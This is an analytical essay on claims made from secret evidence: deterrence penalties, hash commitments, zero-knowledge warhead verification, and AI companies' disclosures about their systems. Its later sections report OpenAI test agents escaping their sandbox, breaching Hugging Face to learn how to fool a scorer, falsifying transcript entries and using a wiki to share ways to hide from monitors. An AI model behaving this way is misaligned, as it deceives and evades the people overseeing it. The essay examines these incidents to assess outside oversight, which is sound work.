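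Even if the argument succeeds, it only justifies keeping a secret and gives no reason to believe claims about it. Mokrosinska gives the example of a man who asks a friend to keep the plans for his birthday party secret from him. He has given up his right to read the friend's letter about the plans, but he has no more reason than before to believe that there will be a party. Similarly, voters can give a minister the right to keep a file closed and still doubt what he tells them about it.

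### How large would the penalty have to be?

Shulman's second strategy needs no trusted reader, only a speaker who is afraid of what will happen later. Suppose a lie would bring a speaker a gain G, and there is a chance q that anyone will ever expose it. If exposure would cost him a penalty F, and he keeps the gain either way, the lie stops paying on average when

q × F ≥ G, or F ≥ G/q.

If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, the penalty must be at least ten times the gain. Delay makes this worse, because people care less about distant losses. With a discount rate r and a delay of T years, the condition becomes

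F ≥ G × (1 + r)^T / q.

Discounted at 5 per cent a year, a loss 25 years away counts for less than a third as much as the same loss today, since 1.05 to the power of 25 is about 3.4. The penalty then has to be about 34 times the gain. The table shows the multiple for other cases at the same rate.

| Chance of exposure | At once | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
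| 50% | 2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 23 |
| 25% | 4 | 6.5 | 14 | 46 |
| 10% | 10 | 16 | 34 | 115 |

Penalties this large are hard to find. A fine of 34 times the gain may be possible for someone who lied to win a small contract. But if the gain is a second term as president, or a war that the speaker badly wants, no court can impose a penalty nearly as large as the gain. A politician worried about next month's election probably also discounts the future at much more than 5 per cent.

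The formula covers deliberate lies, but intent is hard to prove, so a legislature might prefer to penalise any claim that turns out to be false. The size of the penalty then determines how sure people must be before they speak. If a speaker thinks his claim is true with probability p, his expected loss is (1 − p) × q × F. A penalty of G/q, which is just enough to deter a liar, would hardly deter an honest speaker with doubts. With twice that penalty, speaking is worthwhile only for people who are more than 50 per cent sure, and with ten times that penalty, only for those who are more than 90 per cent sure. If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, the tenfold penalty is 100 times the gain. Few people would take a job on those terms, and an official who did might keep quiet about a real threat because he was only 80 per cent sure of it.

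A commenter under Shulman's post proposes financial penalties instead of prosecution, because prosecutors can choose not to pursue a case. The state could withhold part of an official's pay until the files are opened, or the official could sign an enforceable promise to pay if the files show that he misled the public. The commenter notes that a successful liar may become too rich to care about the payment.

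### Why former leaders escape

The people who make the most important secret claims are often near the end of their careers. A president in his last term no longer needs voters, and a minister who makes a claim at 60 will be 85, if he is alive, when the file opens 25 years later. Economists call this a last-period problem, because the threat of future punishment stops working when a person has too little future left. Former American presidents also have broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, under a 2024 Supreme Court decision.

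The evidence may not survive, either. Sagar recalls that officials destroyed documents in the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher, hoped that newly elected representatives would have no reason to go on hiding their predecessors' secrets. But successors have interests of their own. In 2001 President George W. Bush issued an order that let a sitting president withhold the papers of earlier ones, shortly before Reagan's were due to open. Historians expected Reagan's papers to contain material on Iran-Contra and on Bush's father, who had been vice-president at the time. (President Obama revoked the order in 2009.)

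Sagar admits that investigating after the fact sometimes works, as in the Iran-Contra investigation and Britain's Scott Inquiry into arms sales to Iraq. But he says that governments cooperated in such cases because public anger forced them to, and that this anger does not last. He also paraphrases Alexis de Tocqueville's remark that democracies learn from their mistakes, but often too late.

Swiftone, a reader of Shulman's post, seems to have raised the question of time limits on secrecy. According to the reply, some secrets must last a long time, such as the fact that American codebreakers could read Soviet messages, but that time could be divided into short periods. At the end of each period, officials would have to persuade a closed court to renew the secrecy. The periods must be short enough that the people responsible still have something to gain or lose. This is sensible, but the Afghan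 injunction shows that regular reviews achieve little if the judge hears the same evidence each time.

### Sealing a document with a code

A speaker can also commit to a claim now without revealing it until later. In 1610 Galileo thought he had seen two companions beside Saturn (they were its rings). He wanted credit for the discovery but was not ready to announce it, so he scrambled the letters of a sentence describing it and sent them to the astronomer Johannes Kepler. Later he unscrambled them to show what he had claimed. The method was not very secure, because the same letters can spell more than one sentence. Kepler rearranged them into a line about two moons of Mars.

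A cryptographic commitment lets someone prove later that a secret file hasn't changed, without publishing it now. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short code. A common one, SHA-256, gives a code of 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. A minister who says he has a secret report about a weapons plant could therefore publish the report's code now, and if the report is released later, anyone can check that it matches.

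1. His office adds a long random number to the report. Without it, people could test guesses. If the file held only the name of a country, anyone could compute the code for every country in the world and see which one matched.
2. The office runs the report and the number through the hash function and prints the resulting code in a newspaper. Readers learn nothing about the report from it.
3. Years later, the government releases the report and the random number.
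4. Anyone can run them through the same function. If the code matches the one in the newspaper, this is the document that existed on that day, and nobody has altered it since.

The commitment would stop officials from passing off a convincing report written after the event as the original, or from quietly removing a paragraph of doubts before release. But it would not show that the report is true. Nifong could have committed to his case file, and the code would still have matched when he released it.

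Sealing a document also does not show that it is representative. A minister could seal twelve reports, each predicting an invasion in a different month, by publishing a code for each, and later open only the one that came true. Listeners should therefore ask how many codes he published and whether he promised in advance to open all the reports. It is better to seal the whole archive first and let somebody else choose what to open. Suppose officials say that 90 per cent of 1,000 reports support their claim, when only 60 per cent do. If a judge opens 20 at random, the chance that at least 18 support the claim is less than half a per cent. Even so, officials could have removed unfavourable reports before sealing the archive.

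### Proving that two secrets match

A commitment hides a secret completely until someone opens it, which reveals the whole secret. A zero-knowledge proof can convince another person that one precise statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and it has since been applied to nuclear weapons.

A disarmament treaty might require inspectors to confirm that the objects a country is dismantling are real warheads, even though the country keeps its warhead designs secret. The usual proposal is an information barrier, an electronic box that measures the object and shows only a green or a red light. But the country has reason to fear that the box stores the measurements, and the inspectors have reason to fear that the country has rigged the light.

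In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid taking the secret measurement, which they explain with marbles. Alice has two cups that she says hold the same number of marbles, and she wants to convince Bob without telling him the number. If the number is 37, she privately puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both. He finds 100 in each, as he would whatever the secret number was.

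If Alice is cheating and the cups hold 37 and 30, she can prepare buckets of 63 and 70. This works only if Bob pairs them the way she hopes, which he does half the time. If they repeat the test five times with fresh buckets, her chance of getting away with it falls to 1 in 32.

In the real design, the cups are warheads and the marbles are neutrons. A beam of neutrons passes through the object to a bank of detectors that count them without electronics. Beforehand, the owner loads each detector with the complement of the count it should receive, like a photographic negative. The inspectors choose which set of detectors goes with which object. If an object matches the reference warhead, every detector ends with the same total, apart from random noise, and the inspectors see a blank picture. If someone has removed or replaced material, part of a pattern appears, so an owner who cheats also risks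 revealing some of the design.

The 2014 paper tested this only in computer simulations. Two years later Sébastien Philippe and colleagues, including Glaser and Goldston, built a working version and used it to tell apart arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. The kind of neutrons they used do not distinguish isotopes very well, which matters because weapons uranium differs from ordinary uranium mainly in its isotopes. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a different method that can distinguish them. It passes the radiation through a foil whose composition only the owner knows, so the inspectors can compare two objects but cannot work back to either design. The group also tested its method on stand-ins for warheads.

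All these methods prove that two objects match, so if the reference object is a fake, identical fakes will pass. Glaser and his co-authors suggest that inspectors could pick the reference at random from missiles on active duty, since a country is unlikely to rely on dummies for its defence. This strategic reasoning gives inspectors good reason to believe the reference is genuine, but it is not a mathematical proof.

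Zero-knowledge proofs also work for files. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson showed, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that such a proof exists for any statement that a computer could quickly confirm if given the right secret information. So officials could in principle prove that a sealed message carries an ally's digital signature, or that at least seven of ten sealed reports rate a claim "likely", without showing a word of them. But no zero-knowledge proof could have shown that Curveball was telling the truth, because a computer could not have confirmed that even with all of his debriefings in its memory.

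### What each method leaves to trust

| Method | What the public learns | How soon | Whom the listener must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers, inspectors and reviewers | A verdict, sometimes with a summary | Usually weeks to years | The checkers, and often the officials who supply their files |
| Punishment after disclosure | Potentially the whole file | Often decades | Whoever keeps and releases the files, and whoever decides to punish |
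| Commitment | The date at once, the document only on opening | Seconds to seal, any time to open | Whoever wrote the document and chose which ones to seal |
| Zero-knowledge proof | One precise fact | Quickly, once the system exists | Whoever supplied the reference object or signed the data |

For a claim about what a foreign leader intends, only the first two methods are much use, because there is no precise fact to prove. The methods work better together. Suppose a minister has to publish a code for his file on the day he cites it. An oversight committee reads the file and confirms that it produces the same code, so he cannot show the committee one version and a later inquiry another. The law then requires him to open the file to a judge after five years. If this raised the chance of exposing a lie from 10 to 60 per cent, the penalty needed to deter it would fall from 34 times the gain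 to about twice. The law would also have to treat a failure to open the file as an admission that the claim was false. Otherwise, a minister with an embarrassing file could avoid exposure by claiming to have lost the random number needed to check it against the code.

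## How should outsiders treat an AI company's claims about its own systems?

An AI company that makes claims about its own systems is in much the same position as a minister with a classified report, except that it usually decides for itself what to keep secret. Normally only its own staff can inspect four kinds of material:

- *Unreleased models.* OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both use models internally that nobody outside can try.
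- *Internal tests.* The company chooses which results to publish. It may also run tests with its safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do.
- *Training records.* These show which behaviour the company rewarded while it trained a model, so they may explain why the model later misbehaved.
- *Usage logs.* These show what people ask a model to do and what it does in response.

The researchers who built a model usually have expertise as well as access, so they are both database-experts and analyst-experts. But far fewer people have the access than have the expertise. Government institutes, universities and rival companies also employ people who can design a good test or interpret a training record. When these people doubt a company's claim, they usually have the skill to assess it but lack the material. Hardwig's argument that a layperson must defer because he could not assess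 the evidence does not apply to them.

A company may also make claims that go beyond its expertise. Its researchers can measure how often a model breaks into a test network, but people who defend banks probably know more about what the same model could do to a bank.

### When a warning is also an advertisement

A company's warning that its own model is dangerous can help the company as well as hurt it, so the warning may deserve less of the extra trust we normally give to people who speak against their own interest. It may bring regulators and lawsuits and delay sales. But security firms will pay for a model that can find flaws in any software, and investors may take danger as a sign of power. The warning may also earn the company a reputation for candour, or help bring in rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The people who wrote the warning may sincerely believe it even though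 it also promotes the model.

It helps to ask whether the company is admitting that its system is powerful or that it is flawed. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports OpenAI's admission that the chain of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Few customers would buy a model for that flaw, so admitting it is much closer to a genuine claim against the company's interest than boasting about hacking skill is.

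A listener can also ask what the company gave up. Holding back a model that customers want to buy costs the company money, so it supports a claim that the model is dangerous better than a statement alone does. The company loses less if it is short of computing power and could not have served many customers anyway. Reassuring claims need no such analysis, because a company that says its safeguards work has an obvious interest in being believed.

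### Who could see what in the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools. OpenAI had tried to cut off the test environment from the internet, but some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI said on 21 July that its own agents were responsible.

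OpenAI had all the logs, but for about a week after the breach it did not know what its agents had done. Its technical report of 26 August describes an earlier missed chance, when a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and staff traced it to agents using an internal software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A company that says it knows of no problem may therefore be sincere but not have looked.

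Hugging Face had its own records, so the public does not have to rely on OpenAI for everything. OpenAI says its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its own investigation, and it had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its records. OpenAI is the source for this match, but Hugging Face could easily have contradicted it, so it is well established who attacked and when.

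Three outside researchers then examined the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study risks from AI. Platformer points out that OpenAI let them in voluntarily. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access in unusual detail. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

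OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, it supplied 1,196 more broadly chosen ones, some overlapping with the first set. The researchers then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. This was a good test of whether OpenAI had left out inconvenient transcripts, although OpenAI had also supplied the messages.

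The two reports came out on the same day and agree on much of the story.

| Question | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | Mainly an unreleased research model, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol | The same two, at about 95% and 5% of the agents |
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | To find solutions to their test | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked |
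| Did they falsify their own records? | They tried, but no attempt it saw affected the logs that its graders or monitors see | About 7% of transcripts contained false entries, all small and easy to spot |
| Would the safeguards on OpenAI's products have caught it? | Yes, for most of the dangerous actions, in preliminary tests | Outside their scope, though its filters would probably have blocked many of the actions |
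| Was it part of a wider pattern? | It was an "outlier scenario" | Outside their scope |

The agreement between OpenAI's report and the outside researchers' work is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI drew on that work when it wrote the report. The researchers had not seen the report before it came out, and confirming its claims was not their role.

The disagreement about motive is more informative. The researchers told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents had worked out how to produce an answer for any task within hours of finding one another. But the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. Breaking into another company to learn how to deceive an examiner is more worrying than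 stealing answers, which is a familiar kind of cheating.

An earlier article in Fortune (2026), about Hugging Face's own investigation, also said that the agents were looking for answers. Hugging Face's records showed what the agents did but not why, so only people with access to the agents' reasoning could correct the story. OpenAI's report describes attempts to trick the scorer, so it did not hide the deception, and some agents did want solutions. But someone who read only that report would have misunderstood the agents' main motive.

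The two statements about falsified records can both be true if OpenAI meant that no agent had changed a log after it was stored. Agents could still make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and some did. A reader of OpenAI's statement would probably not have guessed this.

The researchers could not read so much material in six days, so they handed most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They say that these agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and that they cannot rule out that the agents lied to them.

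OpenAI also defined the period under review, and the investigation covered only seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. The company could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed at most thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The researchers say they note every removal that was important to their conclusions, such as some details of how OpenAI had trained the main model. With a frankness rare among checkers, they also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

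### The incident that nobody outside was asked to examine

In early September the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a largely dormant German wiki about programming. The agents had made more than 15,000 edits in about two months, sharing tips on cheating and on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. According to Nolan, OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees.

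OpenAI said the incident resembled others it had already disclosed. The comparison is partly fair, because its August report describes agents leaving messages for one another in May. Wijk and colleagues also mention in a footnote that several researchers told them about improvised message boards going back to May. But OpenAI had blamed the Hugging Face breach on a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", and the wiki makes at least some of those events look less rare.

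A listener should also reconsider what OpenAI's silence means. Suppose he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company had a serious incident last year that nobody outside could see. If the company would disclose such an incident nine times in ten, hearing nothing should lower his estimate to about 9 per cent, but if it would disclose only two in ten, his estimate should fall only to about 44 per cent. OpenAI's record in these two cases suggests the lower rate, since it announced the Hugging Face breach after the victim had gone public and confirmed the wiki incident after a news agency had reported it. But these are only two cases, and OpenAI says it found the connection to the breach only a day before announcing it.

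A company's silence is worse when it follows a direct question. Representative Pat Ryan said that after the Hugging Face breach, he and a colleague asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and the company refused to answer. Nolan notes that no American law required OpenAI to disclose them. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable models within 15 days, and the most severe incidents within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

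### How dangerous was Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic shared the model with a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation instead of releasing it, so that the group could fix important software first. It could not publish most of the flaws because over 99 per cent were still unpatched, according to daily.dev, a site that collects links for programmers, in its summary of Anthropic's technical post.

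Anthropic claimed that the model was very good at hacking and that it had already found a very large number of flaws. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, could check the claim about skill because it had early access to the model. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, notes that AISI had given AI models the same tests since 2023, so it could compare the model's results directly with those of earlier models.

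AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models", with continued improvement on single hacking challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level challenges. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a 32-step attack and took over a whole simulated company network, which no earlier model had managed. The network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result is weak evidence of what the model could do against a well-defended company.

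A month later AISI tested a newer version, which took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) also reports that the newer version completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one could lead by at least that much in roughly one comparison in eight.

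These tests support Anthropic's main stated concern. Writing for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most concerned about the model's ability to build a complete attack from separate steps, which is also where AISI found the larger improvement.

AISI did not check Anthropic's count of thousands of flaws. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, complains that the count appears in Anthropic's announcements but not in the 244-page document describing its tests of the model. That document also has no list of flaws and no false-positive rate. Anthropic had a good reason not to list unpatched flaws, but it could have said how many flaws the software's owners had confirmed, or how many reports had turned out to be mistaken, without helping an attacker.

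The software's owners are best placed to confirm a reported flaw. Microsoft can tell whether a flaw reported in Windows is real, and a company that admits to a serious flaw in its own product is speaking against its interest. But several of these companies were Anthropic's partners in the project, so their general praise for the model deserves less weight than their confirmation of a specific flaw. Once an owner publishes a fix, other security researchers can examine the flaw too.

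Anthropic seems to have published cryptographic commitments for some of the flaws. Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), a secondary source, reports that Anthropic used the hash function SHA-3 to publish codes for descriptions of flaws in FreeBSD, an operating system, that it could not yet disclose. These codes can show that Anthropic had written the descriptions by April, but codes for a few flaws cannot support a claim of thousands. To support that claim, Anthropic would have to commit to the whole list and let somebody else choose which entries it reveals.

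Some sceptics accept the test results but doubt that they justify alarm. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiled the public evidence, they argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet caused no catastrophe when it launched. If a rival could match Mythos Preview so soon, the model was less exceptional than Anthropic's announcement suggested. But GPT-5.5's results also support Anthropic's broader claim that AI models had become very good at hacking. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, because it depends on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how many attackers tried.

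### What does it mean that Claude "leads" 26 per cent?

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, based on work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The meaning of "leads" matters, because people still supervise this work. Anthropic defined the category, owns the records and used its own models to make the ratings, as it acknowledged when it published the figure.

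The claim could help Anthropic by showing customers and investors that Claude can do difficult research. It also supports *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published five days earlier in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and governments to coordinate the pace of AI development. But the claim may also lead to stricter regulation of Anthropic. A listener can't correct for the company's interest without knowing which of these effects mattered most to Anthropic.

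The ratings could be wrong without anyone intending it. Suppose Claude leads 15 per cent of the work, and the rating model correctly labels 95 per cent of these cases but also mislabels 14 per cent of the work that people led as led by Claude. The reported share would then be about 26 per cent. But constant error rates like these cannot explain the rise, because they would have produced a figure of at least 14 per cent in February too. Either Claude's share grew a great deal or something about the ratings changed, such as the model that made them or the records it rated.

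No outside organisation appears to have checked the figure. Someone with access to the records could do so fairly easily by drawing 200 pieces of work at random and asking people who had not seen the ratings to judge who had led each one. That sample would give the share to within about six percentage points. It would not settle whether "leads" is a sensible name for the category, but outsiders could judge that from a few examples.

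### What access do outside checkers get?

Outside checks on AI companies differ mainly in how long the checker can look and who can stop the check. The table shows four such checks as of early October 2026.

| Check | Access | Who can end it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators under confidentiality terms | Selected models, data or staff, usually for a limited time | The company | In use; OpenAI and Anthropic have both allowed it |
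| Embedded evaluators | Continuing access from inside the company, at least in principle | The company | Anthropic has committed to it, and OpenAI has pledged to match this |
| The White House accord's auditor | Review by an external auditor, alongside internal controls and a board committee | The company, since the accord is voluntary | Six companies signed on 29 September 2026 |
| Audits under Illinois's SB 315 | An audit under state law | The state | Audits begin in 2028 |

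Evaluators working under confidentiality terms have contradicted a company before, but they depend on it for future access. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that METR's access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that METR has to keep the company's goodwill to continue its work. He would prefer that dozens of people who are not cultivating a relationship with the company get as much time and access as they need.

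Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in his September essay, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Embedded evaluators could notice things the company has not announced. An evaluator inside OpenAI on 27 June might have asked why the test was still running, whereas Wijk and colleagues arrived more than two weeks after the attack. But someone who works beside the company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions. And if evaluators may not publish criticism without permission, the public will have the same problem as with Sagar's oversight committees.

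The White House accord covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and no court can enforce it. President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Auditors may also do very different work from evaluators. They often check whether a company follows its own written procedures, and could approve those procedures without ever testing a model. Such an audit would still have some value, because it could show that alerts like the one on 27 June reach the people responsible for acting on them.

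One advantage of the Illinois audits is that a company cannot end them over results it dislikes. How much they reveal will depend on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may demand to see, and how much of the findings the public can read. In a letter to Altman, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited the Hugging Face investigation as a reason to mandate independent audits under his federal bill. He asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested. Their report describes OpenAI as very forthcoming when they asked for more data, so the narrow scope probably limited them more than any refusal did.

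Outside checks may also become harder as the models change. Wijk and colleagues found the agents' main motive by reading their reasoning. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, a future investigator with the same access would learn less.

### Reasons for secrecy and what critics say about them

Companies give three main reasons for withholding information. Publishing details of their defences could help attackers break in or steal a model. Publishing dangerous results, such as unpatched flaws, could help people misuse them. And how they train their models is a trade secret.

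All three can be good reasons not to publish something, but they are weaker reasons to keep out an inspector who has agreed to confidentiality. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work at OpenAI and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. The comparison is fair on trade secrets but less reassuring on security, because a stolen model is easy to copy and every additional person with access is another possible leak. But OpenAI let three outsiders read more than a thousand full transcripts, so it evidently thought this risk was manageable.

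Some reasons for secrecy also last longer than others. A flaw should stay secret until its owner has fixed it and users have installed the fix. After that, secrecy mostly protects the company from being checked. A training method may stay commercially valuable for years. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Those details might help explain why the model behaved as it did, so a general appeal to trade secrets is not enough to justify removing them. OpenAI could let a government institute read them in confidence and report whether they change the explanation.

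Critics also object to how little time the outside researchers had. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry in which someone has destroyed the wreckage and the investigators have a few days to read thousands of pages. The comparison is too harsh about the evidence, since OpenAI preserved much of it, but fair about the time. The Decoder reported that METR had said a full investigation could take weeks or months and should trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. METR also thought that a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

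Companies can reasonably say that treating those who disclose incidents harshly will teach others to keep quiet. OpenAI received far more criticism for the incident it let outsiders examine than it would have if nobody had known. Wijk and colleagues let this worry influence their drafting. OpenAI says it is developing a voluntary framework for reporting such incidents, but Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, would extend the law so that the public hears about the next one whichever company it comes from. If every company had to report, an honest one would no longer look worse than a rival that kept quiet.

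## How should a user treat an AI system that has information the user lacks?

Most people encounter the problem of hidden information when talking to an AI system rather than when reading a company's announcements. For example, someone asks her bank's AI assistant why her payment was blocked. The answer may depend on an account record, a list of suspected fraudsters and instructions she cannot see. The developer is the company that made the model, the operator is the business that deploys it with its own instructions (here the bank), and the user is the person talking to it.

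### What the assistant can see

An AI assistant may know more than its user because it is more skilled, because it has access to information she lacks, or both. She can test its skill by asking questions whose answers she knows, and developers publish test results, though the public often cannot check them. She cannot use either to learn what is in records she cannot see, such as a bank's. For questions about those records, a mediocre model with access to them is a better source than a brilliant model without it.

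The table separates five kinds of hidden information by who could check what an assistant says about them.

| Hidden information | Could the user check? | Could the operator? | Could the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's instructions | Rarely, unless the operator publishes them | Yes, it wrote them | Only if it keeps the conversation and may read it |
| Private documents, such as bank records | Only those she also has | Yes | Only what appears in conversations it keeps |
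| Web search results | Yes, by opening the pages | Yes | Yes |
| Stored notes from earlier conversations | She knows whether a note about her is true, but may not see all the notes | If it stores them | If it stores them |
| The model's internal states (the numbers it computes as it works) | No | Only if it runs the model itself | It can measure them, but often cannot say what they mean |

Few people check what an AI system tells them, even when checking is easy. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of less than 1 per cent for the share of searchers who click a link to check one of Google's AI summaries. A few careful readers can still protect the rest by reporting mistakes in a public source, but when an assistant tells a customer something about their own account, nobody else will check it.

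The unsupported-claim rate also has different causes here. A minister who claims to have secret evidence he lacks usually has a motive, whereas a language model can describe a document fluently and wrongly without one. But the operator who writes the model's instructions often does have something to gain.

### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that some AI systems could meet Jäger's definition of epistemic authority, if authority depends on being reliable and better placed than the user rather than on having beliefs. He considers AI preemptionism, the view that such a system's output should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. The track-record argument supports this view just as it supports preemption by human authorities. Lange thinks the view looks even more attractive for AI than for humans, because some systems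 are very accurate, do not tire and work without social or economic pressures.

That last advantage disappears when an operator with a commercial interest writes the instructions. Lange rejects AI preemptionism anyway, for three reasons that he thinks apply to AI systems even more than to human authorities:

1. An authority may not have considered all the user's reasons. A system with an impressive record makes people assume that it has.
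2. People can become stuck in a community that teaches them to trust the wrong sources. AI systems can shape what people see, and they give few signs of failure, such as hesitation.
3. People who drop their own reasons may get none in return. A doctor who accepts an unexplained diagnosis from a machine has given up her medical reasoning and has only the verdict.

The second reason is slightly out of date, since chat assistants now often express doubt and show what looks like their reasoning. Whether these signs are reliable is a separate question.

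Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which the output is one reason among others. In his version, the user should withhold or reconsider deference if any of four conditions holds:

- the claim lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

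A user whose small doubts meet none of the conditions simply accepts the AI system's answer. This is closer to preemption than the name "total evidence view" suggests, because on a fuller version of that view, those doubts would still lower her confidence a little. Lange also expects few current systems to qualify as authorities.

The conditions are harder to apply when the system's only advantage is access to information. Suppose the bank's assistant says it blocked the payment because the recipient is on a fraud list. Answering general banking questions well does not show that it has read the list. The user can ask it for something she already knows, such as the date of her last payment, but a right answer shows only that the assistant can see her account. She has also had too few conversations with it to notice recurring errors, though the bank could count them across thousands of customers.

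Informed disagreement is also hard to find. Another company's chatbot does not have the list, so its agreement or disagreement is weak evidence. If she asks the same assistant again, she gets the same model using the same file. To check the answer, she needs a bank employee who can open the record.

The fourth condition is the one she can use in practice. If she has been paying her sister at that account number for six years, she knows something the fraud list may not reflect. She is like the listener who knew that the suspicious plant was a dairy, except that the system will answer her follow-up questions at once. Lange suggests asking the system for an updated assessment in such cases. But assistants sometimes change their answers just because a user pushes back, so a changed answer is weak evidence unless the assistant points to something in the record that explains the change.

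### What the 2026 proposals would add

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, want AI systems to show competence, make falsifiable claims and behave with intellectual virtue before people rely on them. They also want technical records of provenance, which show where information came from. Competence is mostly about skill, while falsifiable claims and provenance matter more when a system has access to information the user lacks. For example, a provenance record could show that a sentence came from a bank's instructions to its AI system and not from the web, without revealing the instructions.

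Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, set three conditions. The first is humility, which means the system must say where its competence ends and what the user should do about it, even when the user presses for a firm answer. The second is "epistemic access", which here means the *user's* ability to see which evidence supports which claim, see how the system found it, and challenge the result. The third is that the system should take users' own knowledge and experience seriously.

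Karnatak and colleagues hold that all three conditions are necessary. Taken strictly, this would mean that users should never rely on an answer drawn from confidential instructions, because they cannot inspect the evidence. That is too strict for a question about a museum's closing time, but more plausible for the legal and medical work the paper mainly has in mind. An operator with a good reason to keep its instructions secret can still offer the last part of access, which is a way to contest the answer before someone who can read those instructions and overrule the assistant.

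### Questioning an adviser about a text one cannot read

Researchers have recreated this situation in experiments while looking for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges to choose between a right answer and a tempting wrong one to hard questions about science fiction stories the judges had not read. In one version, the judge questioned one adviser who had read the story and who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In the other, two advisers who had read the story argued for opposite answers. Most of the human advisers were students from a university debating team.

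Advisers could write what they liked and include a limited number of exact quotations, which the software highlighted as genuine. This gave the judge some evidence that did not depend on anyone's honesty. Judges were right 74 per cent of the time with one human adviser and 84 per cent with two. They saw only about 6 per cent of the story with one adviser and 3.5 per cent with two.

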